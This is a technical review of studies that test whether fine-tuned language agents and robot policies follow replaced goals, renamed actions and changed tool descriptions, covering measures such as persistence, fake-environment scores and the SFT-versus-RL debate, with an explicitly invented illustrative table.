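Liu and colleagues write that this "directly shows that training reduces reliance on task descriptions". That claim is too strong because, as they acknowledge, tokens after the instruction can carry its content, so a model can use the goal without attending to the original words. For instance, an agent that restates its task can read the goal from the restatement. They also call the link between attention and persistence descriptive, because the two measurements use different cases and input formats.

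Their WebShop results show that persistence can be only loosely linked to the share of heads that reduce their attention to the instruction. In Llama-3.2-3B, fewer than half of the heads did so, yet persistence rose from 2.3% to 17.9%. In Qwen3-4B, 65% of the heads did so, and persistence fell.

Other research gives general reasons for caution about measures based on attention. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that very different patterns of attention could produce equivalent predictions in the language models of the time. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) criticises averaging over heads, which $T_i$ does. In its example, Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football report. One head focused on the distances of the kicks, while two others focused on seemingly unrelated parts of the report.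 Averaging treats all three heads as equally informative.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) directly raised the attention weight on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24% in small models. Two models behaved as before, a third showed early signs of harm, and the effects in a fourth roughly cancelled out. These results show that increasing attention to a word does not always increase the word's influence. However, the experiment did not involve instructions, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only over short distances.

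Cohen-Wang and colleagues define tokens as influencing a response if the response would change substantially without them. Task replacement comes much closer to testing this than attention does, because it changes the instruction and observes what the agent does. Persistence is therefore the main evidence that fine-tuning weakens the use of instructions. The attention findings are consistent with that conclusion but add little independent support.

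### Whole episodes with robots

Persistence cannot show whether an agent returns to the new goal after a wrong step, but similar tests on robot policies follow the whole episode. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIBERO-CF, 50 tasks that give new, feasible commands in LIBERO's familiar scenes. It reports a "faithful" score for carrying out the new command and a "biased" score for carrying out the task the robot learned in that scene. The biased score is the whole-episode counterpart of source-action persistence.

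The table gives success in percent for three policies. The first two columns are for LIBERO's ordinary tasks and the last two for LIBERO-CF.

| Policy | Normal command | Command removed | New command, new task done | New command, old task done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

OpenVLA-OFT still completed over two-thirds of the ordinary tasks with no command. The exception was again LIBERO-Goal, where none of the three policies succeeded in more than about 10% of trials without a command. Lian and colleagues similarly found that, on 24 simulated tabletop tasks for a humanoid robot, a policy trained without commands succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them.

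Removing a command and replacing it can give different impressions of the same policy. Without a command, π0 succeeded in only 18.5% of trials, which suggests that it depends heavily on language. But given a new command, it completed the old task almost five times as often as the new one. π0 may need some command to act normally but make little use of its content. A deletion test alone would have greatly overstated how well it follows instructions.

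The high biased scores also rule out general incompetence, since the robots skilfully completed a task other than the one in the command. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) reports a starker case. The study changed the name of the fruit that a robot was told to put on a plate, and the robot reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes.

To test whether the familiar object was drawing the robots away from the correct one, Fang and colleagues removed it and kept the new command. Average success across the three policies doubled, from 20.0% to 40.0%, and the share of trials in which the gripper touched the correct object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. The robots therefore had the skill to succeed in many of the trials they had failed. But removing any object simplifies the scene, so part of the gain may be unrelated to the old task.

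The same failures occurred on a real robot arm. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups and one demonstration for each of the other two. When told to take the left cup, the robot went for the middle one in eight of ten trials. In another scene, it had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When told to put only the apple on the tray, it often added the banana too. This closely resembles a language agent continuing a familiar sequence after its goal has changed.

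*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) examines which part of a command a policy ignores. Hou and Zhao wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes and checked in the simulator that each was physically possible. The policy π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. It succeeded in 29.3% of trials when the new command named a different object to move, but failed in all 260 trials when the command named a different destination. An average over all the new tasks would have hidden this difference, so researchers testing language agents could report changes of object and destination separately.

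Hou and Zhao also give a rule for designing such tests. If a scene has $k$ different tasks and each counts equally, a policy that ignores its command can succeed in at most $1/k$ of trials. The rule assumes that no single behaviour completes more than one task, which is why Liu and colleagues' exclusion of shared steps matters.

Further training on the new tasks had mixed results. Fine-tuning π0.5 on just one of them raised its success on that task from under 4% to 90%, but a policy trained on a single task can succeed without using its command. Training on five new tasks and one original task raised success on the five new tasks from 0% to 28%. When Hou and Zhao included all 40 original tasks in the training data, success on the new tasks reached only 4%.

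### Strengthening the command without retraining

Fang and colleagues propose a remedy, Counterfactual Action Guidance, that leaves the original policy unchanged. At each point, the system computes the movement $a_{\text{cond}}$ that the policy would make with the command and the movement $a_{\text{uncond}}$ that it would make from the images alone. The difference between them is an estimate of what the command contributes, and the system exaggerates it:

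$$a_{\text{CAG}} = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

With $\omega = 1$, this is the ordinary policy. Suppose the images alone would send the gripper 10 cm to the left, towards the familiar object, and adding the command reduces this to 6 cm. With $\omega = 1.5$ the gripper moves 4 cm to the left, and with $\omega = 3$ it moves 2 cm to the right. Too large an $\omega$ makes the movements inaccurate. Fang and colleagues used 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relied more on the images.

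The image-only movement can come from the same policy with a blank command or from a separate policy trained without commands. For π0.5 on LIBERO-CF, the blank command raised success on the new tasks from 13.2% to 16.8%, and the separate policy raised it to 21.7%. Completion of the old tasks fell from 60.9% to 43.5% with the blank command and to 36.2% with the separate policy. The gains on the new tasks were much smaller than the reductions on the old ones, especially for OpenVLA-OFT. With the separate policy, OpenVLA-OFT's completion of the old tasks fell from 78.6% to 41.0%, but its success on the new tasks rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%. Measuring only the old behaviour would have greatly overstated how well guidance worked.

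On the real robot, guidance with the separate policy raised success by 17.2 points on average, but it made each prediction take about 1.7 times as long and nearly doubled memory use. Fang and colleagues note that guidance cannot supply a skill that the policy lacks. The formula also does not apply directly to language agents, because it needs numerical actions. A text version would have to adjust word probabilities instead.

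## Changing the rules or action names that the instruction states

Besides the goal, an instruction often lists the commands the agent can use, gives the value of a playing card, or describes what each tool does. An experimenter can therefore keep the goal and change how the agent has to pursue it. For example, the ALFWorld instruction might require "clean lettuce using sinkbasin" instead of the "with" used in the training episodes. Unlike a paraphrase, this changes the correct action. The environment now accepts only the new form, so an agent that acts exactly as before will fail.

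Tests that change the rules or action names are easier to build than tests that replace the goal, because the experimenter can find the correct new action by translating the old one. They also work in environments like Sokoban, where the goal never varies. But they are narrower, since an agent can read its goal carefully and still write its commands out of habit.

### A card game and a city walk

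In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) concluded that models trained with SFT memorise their training rules, while models trained with RL learn rules that carry over to new cases. This started a dispute over how well fine-tuned models adapt to such changes. They tested Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images, on two tasks.

In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model gets four playing cards and must combine their values into a formula that equals 24, using each card exactly once. The prompt states what the face cards are worth. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the navigation task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions through real city streets. It learned to answer with compass directions such as "northeast", and the test required relative turns such as "slightly left".

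The table gives scores under the new rules, in percent. The RL runs began from a model that had already had some SFT.

| Task | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is in per-step accuracy, the share of individual moves that are correct, rather than in completed routes. The card game scores do count complete solutions, but they started low and rose or fell by less than ten points.

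A low score under a new rule may also mean either that the model kept using the old rule or that it tried the new one and made mistakes. These explanations are harder to tell apart in the card test because the numbers 11, 12 and 13 never occurred in training, where every face card counted as 10. The model therefore had to apply a new rule and do arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers at the same time.

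### Scoring by the old rules

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban. The Sokoban training data paired 3,981 positions from small one-box puzzles with the correct next move, found by a search algorithm. In training, the moves were always called Up, Down, Left and Right. The test prompts renamed them as the numbers 1 to 4, the letters A to D, or an arbitrary set of symbols (\*, &, 1 and M). In the card game, the face cards counted as 10 in training and as 5 or 7 in the simplest tests, so the values themselves were familiar.

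With ordinary SFT, success under the changed instructions typically rose briefly during training and then collapsed to almost zero. To find out why, Lin and colleagues measured validity, meaning whether a response obeys the instruction, regardless of whether it solves the problem. A Sokoban response is valid if it uses one of the permitted symbols. A card response is valid if it gives the face cards their new values and contains a legal formula. Validity was high early in training and then fell quickly, except for Qwen in the card game, where it stayed moderate. The models could therefore obey the new instructions at first but lost this ability as training continued.

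An invalid response could still be gibberish, so Lin and colleagues also built "fake environments", which state the new rule but score responses by the old one. If $r$ is the training rule, $r'$ is the new rule and $y$ is the response, the two scores are

$$\text{Real} = P(y \text{ succeeds under } r' \mid r' \text{ is stated})$$

$$\text{Fake} = P(y \text{ succeeds under } r \mid r' \text{ is stated})$$

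In the fake version of Sokoban, the prompt tells the model to write numbers, but the environment accepts only Up, Down, Left and Right. A model that obeys the prompt cannot make any moves. To solve the puzzle, it has to ignore the stated names, write the old ones and choose good moves throughout. A high fake score is therefore evidence that the model is competent and is ignoring this part of its instruction. If both scores are low, the model has failed in some other way. The fake score is the rule-change counterpart of source-action persistence, but it covers a whole puzzle rather than one step.

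The table shows percentage scores in this order: the score under the original rules, the score under the new rules (real score), and the score when the agent is given the new rules but graded by the old ones (fake score). The real scores come from tests with numbered moves in Sokoban and with face cards worth 5.

| Training | Sokoban, Qwen | Sokoban, Llama | Cards, Qwen | Cards, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
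| SFT on answers | 98 / 0 / 93 | 92 / 0 / 90 | 61 / 23 / 1 | 71 / 0 / 68 |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91 / 89 / 0 | 91 / 91 / 0 | 78 / 71 / 0 | 82 / 64 / 0 |
| SFT on reasoning and answers | 100 / 80 / 3 | 99 / 43 / 32 | 95 / 90 / 0 | 96 / 91 / 0 |
| SFT on reasoning and answers, varied prompts | 100 / 98 / 0 | 99 / 95 / 0 | 96 / 93 / 0 | 97 / 93 / 0 |
| RL | 90 / 69 / 0 | 43 / 28 / 0 | 93 / 80 / 5 | 92 / 87 / 0 |

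After SFT on answers alone, both models solved about nine in ten Sokoban puzzles in the fake environment and none in the real one. They could still solve the puzzles, but they used the move names from training. Llama did the same in the card game.

Qwen's card results are an exception. Its success fell from 61% to 23% under the new rule, but its fake score was only 1%, so the drop did not come from using the old card values. The cause may have been combinations of numbers missing from its training. Without the fake score, Qwen's failure would have looked like a milder case of Llama's.

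After training on written reasoning, Llama sometimes used the new action names in Sokoban and sometimes the old ones. It solved 43% of puzzles when the environment required the new names and 32% when it required the old ones. How well a model adapts also depends on the choice of new names. Qwen, trained on reasoning with a fixed prompt, solved 80% of puzzles when the moves were numbers but only 22% when they were arbitrary symbols. Testing only one renaming could therefore be very misleading.

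### Varying the prompt during training

Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the training prompt never changed. If the moves are called Up, Down, Left and Right in every example, reading the part of the prompt that names them cannot reduce the training loss, so training does not encourage the model to use it. The same is true of a goal that never varies.

To fix this, they made the stated action names and card values informative by varying them during training. For each Sokoban example, they drew four random words as names for the moves and stated in the prompt which direction each word meant. In the card game, they trained with several sets of values, such as 8 for every face card, or 7, 8 and 9 for the jack, queen and king. They did not change the training algorithm.

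With varied prompts, both models learned to look up the names. Their Sokoban success under the numbered moves rose from zero to about 90%, and the fake scores fell to zero. Success under the original names fell by at most seven points. Penalties that kept the model close to its base version also helped, but less than varied prompts. In the card game, a jack had sometimes counted as 7 in training, so the new values were not entirely new, but the improvement was just as clear when face cards counted as 5.

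A model can follow its instructions and still fail Chu and colleagues' card test because the arithmetic is too hard for it. After fine-tuning on varied prompts and answers without written reasoning, Llama solved 64% of card problems when the face cards counted as 5, but only 6% when they counted as 11, 12 and 13, as in that test. Adding written reasoning raised the 6% to 89%. Varied prompts did not reliably help with larger Sokoban puzzles either.

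All of these scores are probably somewhat too high, because for each method Lin and colleagues reported results from the saved version of the model that did best on average across the same tests. This selection is unlikely to explain a rise from zero to 90%, but it makes differences of a few points hard to interpret.

### Where the dispute over SFT and RL stands

Lin and colleagues conclude that SFT can match or exceed RL when the data are right. Their evidence against the claim that SFT inevitably memorises is strong, particularly the results from Sokoban models trained on answers alone. A search algorithm produced those answers, so the models learned to apply new names without RL at any stage.

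The evidence that SFT is as good as RL is weaker. The written reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on the same tasks, so the SFT models learned partly from RL's output. They also don't report any RL agent trained with varied prompts. When the prompt was fixed for both methods, SFT on reasoning beat RL in the card game, but in Sokoban with arbitrary symbols, Qwen solved 55% of puzzles after RL and 22% after SFT.

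The amount of data is another confounder. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that RL usually learns from several attempts at each problem, whereas SFT often learns from only one correct solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one solution per problem scored lower.

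Hou and colleagues then gave SFT as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000, and its score on the other tasks came close to RL's. Adding about 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers, so that the total also matched, raised its score to RL's level. They suggest that these attempts helped because they still contained correct intermediate steps. The best mixture, with 90% of its data from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, outperformed RL.

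This experiment measures transfer from mathematics to other subjects and never changes a stated rule, so it is only indirect evidence about whether a model obeys its instructions. It also used the RL-trained model as a source of data, as Lin and colleagues had done. Together, the studies undermine the general conclusion in Chu and colleagues' title, but not their observation about SFT with a fixed prompt. What varies in the training data affects what a model learns to ignore at least as much as the choice between SFT and RL does.

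### Rewording the commands in ALFWorld

*AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025) made similar changes in ALFWorld, a household task with a dozen kinds of command, which makes it more complex than Sokoban or the card game. The paper changed how the instruction describes the commands and adjusted the environment to match. The agents were versions of Llama-3-8B. Two of them, AgentGym and Agent-FLAN, had trained on ALFWorld episodes among others, but the paper's own agent, shown in the fourth row, had not.

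The table gives the percentage of 134 tasks completed.

| Agent | Original commands | "clean … using" for "clean … with" | "move to" for "go to" | "from … take …" for "take … from …" | No space before item numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.4 | 23.1 | 24.6 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| AgentGym | 61.9 | 29.1 | 49.2 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Agent-FLAN | 67.2 | 21.6 | 51.4 | 27.6 | 52.2 |
| AgentRefine | 44.8 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 54.5 | 45.5 |

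Changing "with" to "using" in the commands for cleaning, heating and cooling eliminated Agent-FLAN's entire advantage over the model without agent training. Such a small change can have this effect because one failed command can make the whole episode fail. For example, an agent that cannot clean the lettuce will not complete the task, even if it does everything else correctly.

Fu and colleagues infer that such agents simply memorise which action goes with which observation, but their results suggest that the agents do not rely on memorisation alone. Every task requires the agent to move around, and Agent-FLAN still completed 51.4% of tasks when "go to" became "move to". It must often have used the new command, either because it read the instruction or because it tried something else after the old command failed. Counting how often the agent's first attempt used the new command would distinguish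 these explanations, which the success rate cannot do.

The published averages include a fifth "perturbation" that changes the training data rather than the instruction. Fu and colleagues removed the ALFWorld episodes and retrained the agents, which reduced success to 5.9% for AgentGym and 1.5% for Agent-FLAN. The conclusion holds without this test, because the four instruction changes alone cut average success to 37.5% for AgentGym and 38.2% for Agent-FLAN.

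A language model generated AgentRefine's training data by inventing environments, each with its own objects and valid commands, and playing through tasks in them. The episodes included mistakes followed by corrections, and the agent learned from the corrections but not from the mistakes. Fu and colleagues say this practice in self-correction made the agent more robust.

In a follow-up experiment with a smaller training set of 8,000 examples, they compared agents trained with and without the corrections. Average success across the original commands and the four changes was 48.5% with the corrections and 48.8% without them, and the scores varied by about the same amount. The corrections therefore did not produce the robustness. It more likely came from the variety of invented environments, which made the list of commands informative, as Lin and colleagues' random names did. AgentRefine had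 also never practised ALFWorld's commands, so it had no habit of using them.

In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the agent, without fine-tuning it, and trained a separate model to judge its attempts. The agent made five attempts at each task, and they kept the one that the separate model rated highest. This system completed 54.5% of ALFWorld tasks with the original instruction and between 48.5% and 54.5% under five numbered perturbations. The agent had not been fine-tuned on the old commands, which may explain why it performed well with new ones. However, it had five attempts at each task, while the other agents had one. *AgentRM* also adds little independent evidence about those agents, because it reuses the scores that Fu and colleagues had published.

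These studies extend a 2024 finding by Aissi and colleagues that agents trained with one prompt format do worse with others. Unlike those agents, an agent in the altered ALFWorld has to write something new, not just understand a new layout.

### Renamed tools, forbidden tools and changed formulas

Many agents act by calling software tools, which the instruction describes by name, purpose and inputs. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when these descriptions change, in experiments called OpenAgent. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either SFT or GRPO to answer questions about places in Beijing using twelve tools. One tool looks up a place's coordinates, and another finds a phone number from coordinates. Lv and colleagues replaced the real names and phone numbers with random ones so the agent could not answer from memory.

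The training set had 6,050 examples, and the 880 test questions concerned places that were not in it. Lv and colleagues changed the descriptions in several ways, usually one tool at a time:

- **Synonyms:** the tool `search_map_coordinates` became `lookup_location_latlong`.
- **Small additions:** `get_adult_cost_by_name` became `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`.
- **Random names:** a tool got a meaningless name such as `Tool_c3d8`, so only its description revealed what it did.
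- **Forbidden tool:** a familiar tool kept its name, but its new description ruled out its old use, and a new tool did the job instead.
- **Changed formula:** a tool that had returned half the original ticket price now returned a tenth of it.
- **Reversed order:** the tools required different inputs, so the agent had to call them in a new order.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the end of training, averaged over the tools tested.

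| Test | Before fine-tuning | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tools | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Synonyms | 27.2 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| Small additions | 29.3 | 76.7 | 90.6 |
| Random names | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Forbidden tool | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Changed formula | 29.2 | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| Reversed order | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |

The SFT agent lost accuracy in every test. The RL agent handled the new names well and the new formula perfectly, but it too lost more than half its accuracy when the order of the tools changed. Neither agent's accuracy fell as far as the drop to zero in Sokoban, partly because most of these changes affected only one tool and so only some of the questions.

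This dilution can hide a nearly complete failure. About 34% of the questions in the dataset concern prices. If the test has the same mix and half of those questions are about adult tickets, the changed formula for adult prices affects about 150 of the 880 questions. The SFT agent would normally answer about 123 of these correctly, and its total number of correct answers fell by 118, so it may have failed almost every question that the new formula affected. A better test would report accuracy on the affected questions separately.

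One of its wrong answers resembles the cellphone case, in which an agent restated its new task and then carried out the old one. The tool returned a discounted price of 18.8, and the agent noted that the discount factor was now 0.1, but then wrote that 18.8 divided by 0.1 is 94. The correct answer is 188. Dividing by 0.2, the child-ticket factor used in training, gives 94.

### Measuring how agents respond to a changed tool

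Accuracy alone does not show whether an agent clings to an old tool, so Lv and colleagues use some additional measures. The tool error rate is the share of calls that are invalid:

$$\text{TER} = \frac{N_{\text{error}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

This measure rises if the agent keeps calling a tool by a name that no longer exists, but it would miss the failure in the forbidden-tool test, where the old tool still runs and returns a misleading result. For that test, Lv and colleagues count calls to the old tool. The average across the three tools was 3.7 before fine-tuning, 17.7 after SFT and 3.8 after RL, apparently as a percentage of all calls.

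RL therefore left this habit about as rare as it was in the base model, while SFT made it nearly five times as common. When the coordinate tool was forbidden, the RL agent almost never called it, but its accuracy still fell from 91.4% to 73.5%. It also made fewer calls per question than usual, so it may sometimes have answered without looking up what it needed.

Other tests announced a change during the episode. A tool would return an error message saying, for instance, that it now required a different value for one of its inputs. Here the measure is the active exploration score,

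$$\text{AES} = e^{-(n_{\text{old}}-1)}$$

where $n_{\text{old}}$ counts the invalid attempts with the old tool or value. One failed attempt gives a score of 1, two give 0.37 and three give 0.14. The formula does not say how to score an agent that stops trying and invents a result, which the SFT agent sometimes did. Some of the published scores are exactly zero, which suggests that such cases count as zero.

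When the message announced a new input value, the average score was 0.87 before fine-tuning, 0.01 after SFT and 0.95 after RL. When the message recommended a different tool, the scores were 0.90, 0.21 and 0.99. The base model was poor at the task overall but usually followed these messages at once. SFT on episodes in which no tool fails largely removed that ability.

Lv and colleagues argue that RL forces an agent to study the tool descriptions because it penalises mistakes. Their training set-up gives little support to this explanation, because the names and descriptions stayed the same throughout RL and an agent that relied on names alone would have earned the same reward. The scores before fine-tuning suggest instead that the base model could already read descriptions and messages, and that RL preserved this ability while SFT damaged it. Lin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which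 RL also changed models less than SFT did.

The claim that the SFT agent became more brittle as training went on holds in comparison with the base model, but the detailed results show no steady decline after that. In the forbidden-tool test, SFT accuracy averaged 34.7% after 200 updates and 49.8% after 800, and it also rose as a share of accuracy with the original tools. For RL, that share fell from 89% after 40 updates to 75% after 280, although accuracy itself increased. With reversed tools, the SFT agent's accuracy jumped from 15.1% to 39.7% between updates 600 and 800, so conclusions from any single point in training are risky.

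The sandbox is small and artificial, but the main contrasts do not depend on its invented results. When Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a real driving-distance service and retrained both agents, they found the same general pattern.

### Training on altered tools

Lv and colleagues also tried to repair the SFT agent by changing its training data, as Lin and colleagues had done in Sokoban. Their method, Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning, replaces 30% of the ordinary examples with altered ones. Some have renamed tools and reworded descriptions. Others are successful episodes with an unexpected message added, followed by an action that deals with it. The rest contain an error that the agent cannot overcome, and the correct response is to say that the task is impossible.

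The forbidden-tool test gives the clearest evidence that this works. For the adult-ticket tool, accuracy fell by 50.4% of its original value after ordinary SFT and by 4.1% after SFT with the altered examples. It fell by 14.9% when Lv and colleagues used only the renamed and reworded tools. Those examples left the tools' functions unchanged, yet training on them also helped in the test, where the tool kept its name but its function changed. This is what we would expect if the agent had learned to read the descriptions.

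The results for reversed tools are harder to assess because Lv and colleagues report that altered examples reduced the accuracy loss from 28.0% to 9.8%, but the accuracies in their appendix imply that the loss with ordinary SFT was about 52%. The altered training examples also included error messages that recommended another tool, as the test did, which makes the success with error messages less surprising.

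The share of impossible tasks that the agent correctly declined rose from 0.2% to 99.6% with the examples that contained insurmountable errors, and stayed at about 2% or less without them. Like the placeholder test, this measure needs matching solvable tasks on which declining counts as an error.

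## Building a suite and reading its scores

A test suite should change the instruction and the environment separately before changing both at once. Otherwise, it may be unclear which change caused a failure. The suite should also state exactly what changed, because researchers use very different tests to support claims that agents generalise. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues contrast one agent that handles objects in various indoor scenes with another that completes tasks on travel and shopping websites.

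The grid below crosses five versions of the instruction with three kinds of test. Tests in the middle column use the familiar environment but set types of goal the agent never practised. For example, Liu and colleagues left two ALFWorld task types out of training: cooling an object before putting it somewhere, and placing two objects.

| Instruction | Familiar tasks and environment | Held-out task types | New environment |
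|---|---|---|---|
| Original | How well the agent learned its training tasks | Whether its skills extend to new kinds of goal | Whether it can operate there at all |
| Paraphrased | Wording sensitivity on practised tasks | Whether it understands a new kind of goal however the user phrases it | Wording sensitivity without practised routines |
| Replaced | Whether it drops a practised routine when the goal changes | Whether it can switch to a kind of goal it never practised | Whether it finishes a half-done task regardless of the goal |
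| Removed | How much the context reveals about the goal, and whether the agent asks | How much the context reveals when training did not make the goal likely | Whether it asks when it has neither a goal nor a routine |
| Redefined rules | Whether it reads rules that it could have memorised | Whether it applies new rules to new goals | Little, unless the rules resemble ones it already knows |

Redefining a rule in a new environment usually tests little because the agent has no old rule to fall back on, though pretraining can supply one. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed a rule in mathematics problems and stated the new rule in the prompt. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with RL solved 74.8% of the standard problems and 41.2% of the changed ones. In one response, it used the usual order of operations instead of the new one. Three doctoral students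 audited 50 changed problems and judged about 95% solvable, so faulty problems explain little of the drop. However, the drop includes both answers that used the old rule and answers that misapplied the new one, because both were marked wrong.

In a new environment, an agent has no routine to abandon until it has started a task, so the experimenter has to change the goal partway through an episode. *DeRail* (2026) does this with robots in LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene. The robot follows one command for a fixed number of steps and then receives another. The ten tasks give 90 ordered pairs, and only completing the second task counts as success. However, each policy reaches its own state before the switch, so one may face a harder correction than another. Liu and colleagues instead replay a recorded history, which puts every agent in the same state.

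Suppose an agent completes the replacement goal in only 10% of episodes in a new environment. It may be unable to use the environment's commands, it may have misunderstood the wording, or it may be finishing the old task. Telling these explanations apart requires scores from related conditions. If the agent also scores about 10% there with the original instruction, it probably cannot operate in the environment. If paraphrases of the original instruction lower its score similarly, unfamiliar wording may be the cause. And if it switches goals easily in the familiar environment, it probably doesn't disregard changed instructions in general.

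### Checking that the test requires the instruction

A test of instruction following must offer a real choice. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InstructMove*, a robot benchmark, state the condition formally. If $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of goals that look plausible and are physically possible in a scene, $\ell$ is the instruction and $g^*$ is the goal it specifies, then

$$|\mathcal{G}| \geq 2, \qquad g^* \in \mathcal{G}, \qquad \text{only } g^* \text{ matches } \ell$$

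If a scene allows only one sensible goal, an agent can reach it without reading anything.

A quick check is to give a trained agent a wrong or unreadable instruction and see whether its success rate drops. *MESA* (2026), another robot benchmark, gave the policy π0.5 a random instruction in each episode. Success dropped substantially, and the policy succeeded only when it happened to guess the correct task. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reported a different result in parts of LIBERO. With unreadable instructions, one OpenVLA-OFT policy still succeeded in 100% of trials in LIBERO-Object and 82% to 86% in LIBERO-Spatial, but in only 10% in LIBERO-Goal. An ordinary success rate in LIBERO-Object is therefore weak evidence that a policy follows instructions.

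This check can underestimate how much the context reveals, because a trained agent may behave oddly when it sees unfamiliar blank or garbled text. In the masked-instruction control, which avoids this problem, the experimenter trains a separate agent on the same data with the same budget but hides the instruction throughout training and testing. That agent's score estimates what an agent can achieve from the context alone.

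Lian and colleagues' image-only policy is a control of this kind. It performed nearly as well as the ordinary policy in three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. If an ordinary policy failed on those tasks when its commands were removed only at test time, that test alone would make the commands look more necessary than they are.

The control is also useful in new environments. Lian and colleagues trained policies on recordings of real robots and tested them in SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks quite different from the recordings. The policy trained without commands fitted its training data fairly well, with a loss of 0.13 against the ordinary policy's 0.08. But it succeeded in almost no simulated trials, while the ordinary policy succeeded in 55.2%. The visual shortcuts did not work in the simulation, so the ordinary policy's success there is better evidence that it used its commands than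 a high score in LIBERO-Object would be.

For a language agent, the experimenter has to mask every copy of the goal but keep the actions, observations and available commands. The masked agent may still do well if the history reveals the goal, and the control should measure this effect. The suite also needs the base model's scores in every cell, because fine-tuning did not cause a weakness that the base model already had.

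### Scoring by the old goal and the new one

*Encoded but Not in Control* gave robot policies corrupted commands and scored them on whether they completed the original task. Replacing the command with a random sentence lowered this score for all four policies, so the words affected behaviour. But if the replacement had been another feasible command, a policy that obeyed it would have scored as low as one that broke down.

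Scoring each attempt against both goals shows whether the agent completed the new one, the old one, or neither. Stage scores help explain the attempts that completed neither. For example, when the task is to pick up an object, Zhao and colleagues give half a point for reaching the instructed object and half for lifting it.

Moving to the wrong object suggests the robot misunderstood or ignored the instruction, while reaching the right object but failing to lift it suggests poor control. One policy, GR00T N1.7, reached the right object fairly often but rarely lifted it. A shopping test could similarly record whether the agent opened the right product page, and then check what it bought.

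The two parts of the score should appear separately, because an average of 0.5 could mean either that the robot lifted the object in half the trials or that it reached the object every time but never lifted it.

### Two agents with the same success rate

The percentages in this table are invented. Each attempt starts from a recorded midpoint, with a history of actions toward the original goal. Agents A and B are two fine-tuned versions of the same base model.

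| Invented test result | Base model | Masked agent | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Held-out task types** | | | | |
| Original goal stated and completed | 20 | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| New goal stated and completed | 18 | 6 | 52 | 15 |
| New goal stated, old goal completed | 1 | 45 | 4 | 42 |
| **New environment** | | | | |
| Original goal stated and completed | 10 | 20 | 12 | 30 |
| New goal stated and completed | 9 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
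| New goal stated, old goal completed | 1 | 20 | 1 | 18 |

On held-out task types, A and B both complete the original goal 60% of the time. The masked agent completes it 45% of the time without seeing any goal, so A and B may owe much of their success to following the history. When the goal changes, A usually completes the new goal, while B usually completes the original one.

Dividing the old-goal success rate under the new instruction by the rate under the original instruction extends the ratio $R$ from single actions to whole episodes. This ratio is 0.05 for the base model, 0.07 for A, 0.70 for B and 1 for the masked agent. By this measure, fine-tuning barely changed A's task sensitivity but greatly reduced B's. Subtracting the rates would hide B's reduced sensitivity, because the new instruction lowers old-goal success by 19 points for the base model and 18 for B.

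In the new environment, both agents complete the replacement goal in 10% of attempts. Agent A does little better with the original goal, so it mainly needs to learn how the environment works. Agent B can operate there but often completes the original goal instead, so more practice in the environment might not help it follow a changed goal.

### Choices that change the scores

Exact matching works well for persistence, because the experimenter knows which recorded command to look for. Liu and colleagues ignore only differences in capitalization and spacing. Exact matching works less well for checking progress towards a new goal, since several next actions may be suitable. It is then safer to let the episode continue and have the environment check the result.

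Scores also depend on how unreadable responses are counted. Liu and colleagues' replacement test counts them as non-matches. Suppose 100 of 805 responses repeat the old action and another 205 are unreadable. Persistence is then 12.4% across all responses but 16.7% across readable ones. If fine-tuning merely teaches the agent the correct format, the first percentage can rise while the second stays the same. Dropping unreadable responses can also mislead, because the agent may produce them in the hardest cases. A report should give both percentages and the number of unreadable responses.

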